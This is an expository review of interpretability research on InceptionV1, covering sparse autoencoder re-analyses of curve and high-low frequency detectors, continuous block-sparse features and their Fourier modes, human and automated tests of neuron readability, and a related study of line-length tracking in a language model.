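In 2024, Gorton re-analysed the five early layers of InceptionV1 by training sparse autoencoders on each. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as the layers had neurons, and each was trained on five billion samples of activity from ImageNet photographs. Gorton also found that the usual copy of InceptionV1 for newer software contained small errors that changed its behaviour significantly, and corrected them so that the results would apply to the original network.

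To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at a feature visualization and at photographs from ten bands of activation between zero and the maximum. These photographs are a better sample than the published crops for high-low frequency detectors.

For the curve detectors, Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched known neurons. Others responded most to curves at angles where the family had no neuron. The layer had already contained information about those curves in combinations of neurons.

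The autoencoders also split up three neurons. Earlier researchers couldn't classify neuron 44 and suspected that neuron 359 mixed separate features, but they counted neuron 376 as an object boundary detector:

| Neuron | Response of the whole neuron | Main features the autoencoder found |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1, 44 | No clear category | Brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast, complex Gabor filters |
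| mixed3b, 376 | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and one for fur, at the same angle |
| mixed3b, 359 | Curves at two very different angles | Two single-curve detectors and a double-curve detector |

Schubert and his co-authors compared the inputs to four object boundary detectors, including neuron 376. They found that high-low frequency detectors excite neuron 376 about equally whichever side has the texture. That fits the general boundary feature, and the neuron's preference for fur on one side probably comes from other inputs. "Boundary detector" therefore correctly described part of what the neuron does.

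The results for neuron 359 depend on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. Each time, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but a researcher who had stopped at the first setting would have counted three features instead of two.

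Gorton described the work as a very early report and presented selected examples, without trying to show systematically that they are typical. The examples show that a survey of individual neurons misses some features in these layers, but not how many it misses or what proportion of clearly labelled neurons would split as neuron 376 did.

### Features spread across branches

In the mixed layers of InceptionV1, each parallel grid size forms a branch. To save computation, Gorton trained the autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b on one branch each, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose grid size suited it best.

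Later experiments on all of mixed3b contradicted this. The features that relied most on the 5×5 branch, many of them curve detectors, had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight there. Others had almost none there, and many were probably spread over several branches. The detectors Gorton had found were still valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch can't find a feature that depends on several.

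Bozoukov therefore trained on whole layers in 2025, from mixed4a to mixed4e. He replaced the penalty with a fixed limit of 32 active features at a time. Branches in these layers specialise, for example in animals facing left or right, but only partly. He counts one feature, for animals near the bottom of the picture, as specialised in the 5×5 branch, although that branch holds only about 40 per cent of its weight. These layers come after early vision, so his figures are only weak evidence about edge and boundary detectors. However, the mixed3b result shows that features can cross branches in early layers too.

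### One continuous curve feature

Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with directions, but they still treat each feature as a separate item that is either absent or present to some degree. Orientation doesn't come in separate items, since a curve can have any angle. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used a method that allows for this, the block-sparse featurizer. It approximates a layer's activity by

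x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g is a block of several directions and z_g is a list with one number for each of them, which may be negative. The method keeps only the few blocks whose lists are longest in the geometric sense (the square root of the sum of squares) and sets the rest to zero. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and the proportions among its numbers show which version of it is present.

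Two numbers are enough to represent the orientation of a curve. If an arch is (1, 0), the same curve could be (0.71, 0.71) after an eighth of a turn, (0, 1) after a quarter turn and (−1, 0) after half a turn. All the orientations together form a circle. Mathematicians call a continuous shape of this kind a manifold.

A sparse autoencoder tends to divide such a circle into slices. With four directions of length 1, a quarter turn apart, it has to describe the curve at (0.71, 0.71) using two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, which gives a penalty of 1.42. Adding a fifth direction that points straight at this curve lowers the penalty to 1. A curve halfway between the new direction and its neighbour then has a penalty of 1.08, so adding a sixth direction also helps a little. An autoencoder with spare directions will keep adding them, even if the network does nothing special at those angles.

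*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this outcome shattering when each direction marks one region of the shape, and dilution when many overlapping directions jointly represent the shape. Goodfire, the company behind the block-sparse method, points out that a group of such features can still reconstruct the whole shape. Gorton's new curve detectors are therefore real in the sense that the layer does distinguish those curves, but their number may depend more on the autoencoder than on InceptionV1.

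Fel and colleagues applied their method to InceptionV1 and showed the network drawn curves at different orientations. A single block stayed active at every orientation, whereas each neuron and each autoencoder feature had responded only to a limited range of orientations.

This result is less striking than it sounds because the block had 16 dimensions. Each neuron is one dimension of a layer's activity, so ten curve detectors would fit into the block whether or not they formed anything continuous. The method did group these directions without being given the groups in advance. But a single block covering the whole family doesn't show whether the network represents one feature or ten.

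Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers a more direct test of continuity. In it, Chris Olah asks what distinguishes a continuous feature from a collection of separate features that occur together. If a network represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, he writes, this would suggest a continuous feature. Curve detectors pass a similar test. Their responses overlapped in the 2020 rotation experiments, so the layer represents an intermediate angle with an intermediate pattern of activity.

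Fel and colleagues also have quantitative support for blocks, though not from InceptionV1. They built artificial data by adding points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a sparse autoencoder. Since the data matched the method's assumptions, this shows that blocks work if those assumptions hold.

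They also compared the number of bits needed to describe the activity of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. Picking one block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas picking any four directions out of 4,000 takes about 43. Larger blocks need more numbers to describe the activity within them, which adds bits. The total was smallest for blocks of two to four dimensions.

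### Three Fourier modes, and whether they mean anything

Having found a block for curves, Fel and colleagues examined how its output changes as a drawn curve turns through a full circle. The output is a list of numbers that returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so it can be written as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = average + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Here θ is the curve's angle, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers. Each value of ω is a Fourier mode. Mode 1 repeats every 360 degrees and can represent the full direction of the curve. Mode 2 repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for an arch and a bowl. Mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees. These three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, or 89 per cent in total.

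An obvious objection is that any repeating signal can be written as a sum of enough waves. Finding some variance in modes 2 and 3 therefore doesn't prove that the network has put anything there. Fel and colleagues raise the objection themselves and answer it with a null baseline, a test of what the same procedure reports when there is nothing to find. They kept mode 1 of the network's response and replaced everything else with random noise of equal total size, then passed the result through the same trained block:

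| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Baseline: mode 1 only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline: mode 1 and noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The measured shares of modes 2 and 3 are 470 and 314 times as large as with noise. The block doesn't create these modes either, because an input with only mode 1 produces an output with only mode 1. The raw response also contains more of both modes than the block's output does.

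The baseline rules out noise, but the modes could still simply describe the shape of ordinary tuning curves. For example, a neuron might respond only to curves within 45 degrees of its preferred angle, with a response that falls off as cos 2θ, where θ is the difference from that angle. A single wave can't produce a bump that narrow, so the tuning curve needs several modes. Four of them account for 45, 31, 16 and 6 per cent of its variance, close to the shares for the raw response. A family of such neurons with different preferred angles has the same shares, because shifting a tuning curve to another angle doesn't change them.

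A family of separate detectors, each tuned to its own range of angles, would produce much the same modes. Fel, Kowal and Byun call the modes "symmetries the model has learned" in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, which goes further than the evidence. They also suggest that the responses of some InceptionV1 neurons repeat every 180 degrees because those neurons read from mode 2. But a block is a combination of neurons' responses, so this may only describe the same neurons in other terms. One could test this by altering mode 2 in the running network, leaving mode 1 alone, and seeing which later neurons change. Fel and colleagues did change activity within blocks of an image generator, but they report no such experiment on InceptionV1.

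The extra modes could still be useful to the network. Olah warned in 2024 against dismissing the components of a continuous feature after the first few as noise, because a network may need them to tell neighbouring points apart. On a plain circle, the patterns for two curves 30 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87. If modes 2 and 3 form their own circles at right angles to the first, the similarity falls to about 0.68, based on the shares that Fel and colleagues measured. Later neurons could then distinguish the two curves more easily.

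### What changes in the original reading

The basic finding about the curve detectors still holds, and so does the account of how the network builds them. Gorton's features and the block from Fel and colleagues confirm that this part of the network represents the orientation of curves.

Individual neurons become less important. The 2020 study treated the family as ten detectors with some gaps between them. If orientation is continuous, the ten neurons are more like points along a range, and the layer may still have information about the angles between them. Whether one neuron responds only to curves also matters less. Part of neuron 379's output came from photographs that Nick Cammarata had labelled as something other than curves, and some of that output could belong to other features that share the neuron. An autoencoder could test this by showing which of its features are active on those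 photographs.

Dividing the layer into neurons is still not arbitrary, because InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each neuron separately, and the next layer receives the neurons' outputs, not the coordinates of a block. The ten curve neurons exist in the network whatever method researchers use, while Fel and colleagues have good reason to call the slices found by an autoencoder a product of the method.

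Two neurons could represent a circle with a sine and a cosine, so it is an open question why a network would divide it among about ten. Olah and Josh Batson studied this in the 2023 notes with a toy network whose features lay around a circle, varying how finely the network had to tell neighbouring angles apart. They described a tendency for continuous features to break up into discrete units and wondered whether these units are what researchers mean by features. They called the results extremely preliminary and noted that, at the finest scale, the break-up might be a failure of training.

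### What the continuous account predicts for high-low frequency detectors

Nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of the high-low frequency family with either method. Gorton's autoencoder for mixed3a may well contain relevant features, because it covered the 3×3 branch, which includes the detectors whose weights Schubert and his co-authors factorised. However, the published examples don't include any such features.

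The weights give some reason to expect a continuous feature. In the earlier worked example, a detector for texture on the left applies a Sobel grid to the HF-factor, and one for texture at the top applies the same grid turned by 90 degrees. Adding the two gives a third detector:

```
  texture left       texture above          sum
   1   0  -1           1   2   1         2   2   0
   2   0  -2     +     0   0   0    =    2   0  -2
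   1   0  -1          -1  -2  -1         0  -2  -2
```

The sum responds most to texture in the upper left. Other mixtures of the first two grids give detectors for other angles, so before ReLU the family could depend on two numbers, the change in texture from left to right and the change from top to bottom. The fifteen neurons would then all sample the same quantity, the direction and size of the change in texture. Researchers could test this without new training by checking whether the spatial weights of all fifteen detectors are close to mixtures of two grids.

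The continuous account also predicts that a single block in mixed3a would stay active for a high-low border at any angle. The block might need a few more dimensions for properties such as the ratio between the two frequencies or the preference for green and magenta. A sparse autoencoder should find features at angles between those of the fifteen neurons, and more of them as it gets more directions. If it found about fifteen however many directions it had, this would suggest that the fifteen are separate features in the network.

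The Fourier modes should differ between high-low frequency detectors and object boundary detectors. High-low frequency detectors are selective for polarity, so their family must include mode 1. If the real tuning curves are as broad as in the worked example, roughly a cosine with its negative half cut off, modes 1, 2 and 3 would account for about 84, 15 and 0 per cent of the variance. A boundary detector that ignores polarity responds the same way when the boundary is rotated by half a turn, so it can have only even-numbered modes.

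*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes a method that could test this difference in symmetry. Gorton trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to predict a layer's responses to 16 rotations of a picture, and their mirror images, from its response to the original picture. Each feature then has a separate direction for every version of the picture, and comparing these directions shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. In mixed3b, curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also did so after half a turn. The method grouped features into families similar to those researchers had assembled by hand. If the method were also run on mixed3a, high-low frequency features should behave like curves, and the boundary features of mixed3b that ignore polarity should behave like lines.

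## How typical the case is: counts, human tests and larger models

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and his co-authors present the detectors as evidence that researchers can understand less intuitive features as well as highly intuitive ones, such as curves. If general tools were enough to explain a feature that nobody had expected, they may also work on unfamiliar features in later layers and other networks.

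One case shows that such features can be understood, but not how often the same tools will work. High-low frequency detectors were unexpected but not very strange. Photographers already had a word for blurred backgrounds, and a short sentence describes what the neurons detect. A feature that people have no words for, or can't see at all, would be a harder test.

### The team's own count

In his 2020 slides, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. Early vision, the first five layers, has 1,056 neurons. If "coverage" means the share of neurons understood, the team understood about 845 neurons in early vision and about 2,150 in later layers, or about a quarter of the neurons there. The lower share in later layers may partly reflect effort, because the team chose to begin with early vision.

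These figures rest on the team's own judgement. Its members spent months on a few neurons and only minutes on many others. They sorted the early neurons into families by hand, and warned that some families were grouped for convenience. Gorton also found that the label for neuron 376, a boundary detector, was incomplete.

The difficulties begin within early vision. Many neurons in mixed3b are too complex to describe simply in terms of edges or textures, but don't yet detect any particular object. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body parts, but they also respond to many other things.

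### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures optimised to activate it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things and not to some subtle property they share. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 combinations of meanings.

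They also found that InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs after it has already distinguished them. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and his colleagues think that this mixing saves neurons, through superposition, and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

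High-low frequency detectors were easier to find than this car feature because each is a single neuron. If the network had spread them over dog neurons, a search for the photographs that most excite each neuron would have produced dogs, and researchers would have had no puzzling picture to explain. Olah asks in his slides whether networks contain "hidden features" that researchers never see because each feature is always a small part of many neurons. He also mentions that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn meaningful features.

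### Tests with randomly chosen neurons

Researchers can't tell how readable other neurons are from the ones they pick to write about. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 randomly chosen neurons from nine networks. They used a test designed by Borowski and colleagues, in which participants choose between two photographs. More than 1,900 people took part online, and about 30 judged each neuron.

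People chose correctly in about 80 per cent of trials for every network when photographs were the references. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Optimised pictures helped less than photographs for all nine networks.

The score of 80 per cent comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph is among those in ImageNet that activate the neuron most and the other is among those that activate it least. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and people who had seen optimised pictures did little better than guessing. Some neurons that were easy to interpret in the first version became harder. The published crops for high-low frequency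 detectors also come from the extreme end of the range, so finding them convincing doesn't show that a reader could predict how the detectors respond to less extreme photographs.

Even the easy scores are partly due to the shortcut Colin and colleagues identified, ruling out the wrong photograph. ResNet-50's score of 83 per cent is only 23 points above what people achieved with almost uninformative references. The difference is about 27 points for the transformer ViT-B/32, which puts it ahead of ResNet-50 on this measure despite its lower raw score of 80 per cent.

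Human tests are also expensive. Covering all of InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000, by the 2023 estimate. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program take the test instead. For each new photograph, the program calculates how closely it resembles the exciting references and subtracts how closely it resembles the unexciting ones. If the result is Δ₁ for the correct photograph and Δ₂ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

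p = σ(α × (Δ₁ − Δ₂))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a difference of zero, and α sets how much a given difference counts. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons. Because the human results are noisy, even a perfect program would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the neurons predicted to be easiest and hardest in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. When 236 new participants judged them, the neurons predicted to be easy were easier than random ones, and those predicted to be hard were harder.

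They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, and InceptionV1 scored highest. The high-low frequency detectors were therefore discovered in an unusually readable network, and a success rate from InceptionV1 is probably too optimistic for others. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. But network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the differences came from how many very hard-to-read neurons each network had.

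The program gives high scores to neurons whose exciting images look alike, which isn't quite the same as being understandable. An untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its neurons respond to colour. The program might also give a low score to a high-low frequency detector, which people can explain in one sentence, because the images that excite it, such as a hummingbird, a microphone and an MP3 player, don't look much alike.

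### Newer networks and autoencoder features

For their main experiment in 2026, Colin and his colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that have no wrong photograph to rule out. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the last layer of six vision transformers. Participants saw photographs that excited a feature, maps of where it responded and an optimised picture. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. A click on a spot with an average response scored 50 and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were, with 1 as the maximum:

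| Network | Training | Score for clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

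The four networks trained without category labels were all harder to interpret than ViT-B, a network of the same size that, like InceptionV1, was trained on labelled photographs. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions. A researcher's feeling of having understood a feature is therefore weak evidence. This is a reason to value the drawings and weights in the high-low frequency case more than the statement that the neurons are "simple and elegant".

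Networks whose features responded within small areas were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. This favors high-low frequency detectors, which have small receptive fields. However, the 2023 study by Zimmermann and his colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual neurons and found no reliable one.

Autoencoders don't guarantee readable features either. In a first, exploratory comparison, the 2024 study found no systematic difference between a layer's neurons and two kinds of autoencoder feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions for patches of a few images that excited a feature, along with the feature's response to each patch, and had it guess what the feature detects. A language model then used the guess to predict the feature's responses to other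 images, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real responses. The researchers checked this method in a study with people. The scores did not correlate with standard measures such as sparsity and reconstruction error, and those measures did not correlate with each other, so whether autoencoder features count as readable depends partly on the measure.

### Was this an easy case?

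Human tests give only limited support to the objection that high-low frequency detectors were an easy target partly because they lie close to the input. In 2023, a layer's position strongly predicted how readable its neurons were in only two of nine networks, and in both the later layers were easier. The automated score from 2024 starts high, falls over the first fifth of a network, rises through most of the rest and drops again at the end. The detectors are in mixed3a, about a third of the way through InceptionV1, which isn't an especially favourable position. But these tests only measure how well people match images. Being close to the input helps more with tracing a response back through the weights, and no comparable test has measured how easy that is for random neurons.

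Suitable test images were also easy to draw, because they varied only in an angle and a ratio of two frequencies. A dog's head can't be described by such a short list of numbers. Olah and colleagues suggested rendering dogs' heads from a three-dimensional model, but admitted that some of their methods take a lot of effort for later features. They expected arguments from weights to remain easy to apply. That seems too optimistic for layers full of neurons like the one for cats and cars, where many weights have several possible meanings.

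Hindsight is another problem, because once people have heard "fine texture on one side, smoothness on the other", they can see it in every crop. The drawings and the factorisation are good evidence against this concern, since both could have contradicted the description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends giving people an explanation, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. Researchers could use this procedure to measure how much the description itself explains.

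Finally, researchers publish more successes than failures. The InceptionV1 team partly avoided this bias by surveying every neuron in the early layers and reporting the ones they couldn't explain. Random sampling avoids it more completely. The results suggest that people can learn something about most neurons, but not that they could fully explain how the network computes and uses most of them. Researchers have attempted full explanations for only a few families of neurons, which they chose themselves.

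### A language model that tracks line length

The closest parallel in a language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. A language model receives text as a list of numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word, so its input doesn't show where a line ends on the page. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

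Gurnee and his colleagues extracted features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found ten that respond to the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to the curve detectors in vision networks, because in both cases a family of detectors with overlapping ranges covers a continuous quantity.

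Like curves, the counts can also be described as a continuous feature. The model's average activity for each count from 1 to 150 forms a twisting line, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. The twists help the model tell neighbouring counts apart without a separate dimension for each. Olah had suggested that the extra components of a continuous feature provide this benefit.

The model then compares the count with the line width using attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. One head rotates the representation of the counts until each count matches a slightly larger width, so the match is strongest when the current line is nearly full. On its own, this head would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but other heads match best at different distances from the end of the line, and together they remove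 the ambiguity. Later features combine the space left with the length of the next word.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's activity as it ran. When they replaced the activity for one count with the activity for another, the model changed its decision about breaking the line. After finding one of these heads, they also predicted that there had to be more. They found that some heads attend to the symbol pair "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text disrupted the model's line breaks. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

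The researchers were also confused at first, and this time they explained why. They searched the model for quantities they expected and made little progress, partly because they didn't know to separate the width of the line from the current count. Then they found dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and couldn't tell them apart by looking at examples. They could tell them apart only after testing them on text they had wrapped to known widths, which served the same purpose as the drawings of fine and coarse patterns.

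The language-model study is good evidence that the approach can work in a very different kind of network, but weaker evidence that it usually works. Chris Olah contributed to both studies. The team chose a task that the model does well and that a program can vary, so the language-model study shares some of the advantages of the vision study. Gurnee and his colleagues call their result an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and say that the geometric approach is resource-intensive and hard to apply to concepts that can't be described by a simple number. They also left open how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines. Even their list of separate features was more complicated than it had to be, which they call a "complexity tax".

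### Does the history of vision research encourage or warn?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, regard the early work on vision networks as a warning. Physiologists once hoped that cells selective for a face or an oriented bar would explain how animals recognise objects, but later had to study how populations of cells represent information together. Researchers on vision networks repeated this history, first finding interpretable neurons and then learning that selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Hu and colleagues see the same risk in current work on language models, where researchers may treat an interpretable feature as a mechanism before they have shown what it does.

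They recommend asking separately whether the neuron is the right thing to study, whether the network uses the information, what role the neuron plays, how the parts depend on each other and what stays the same across networks. For high-low frequency detectors, the evidence on similarity across networks is strong, because Schubert and his co-authors found the same two factors in several networks. The evidence that the networks use the information is weaker, since it comes from the size and layout of weights. The line-length study has stronger evidence of use because it includes interventions, but it examines a single model in detail.

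Hu and his colleagues don't reject the whole approach. They cite language-model studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same throughout training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. If that is common, an explanation could still hold when the neurons or features involved are different from the ones researchers first studied.

But they also warn that even an intervention can mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary problem. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. Ablating the high-low frequency detectors could mislead in a similar way. Neuron 345 has other cues, so it might still respond to most object boundaries in photographs without these detectors, even if it normally uses them.
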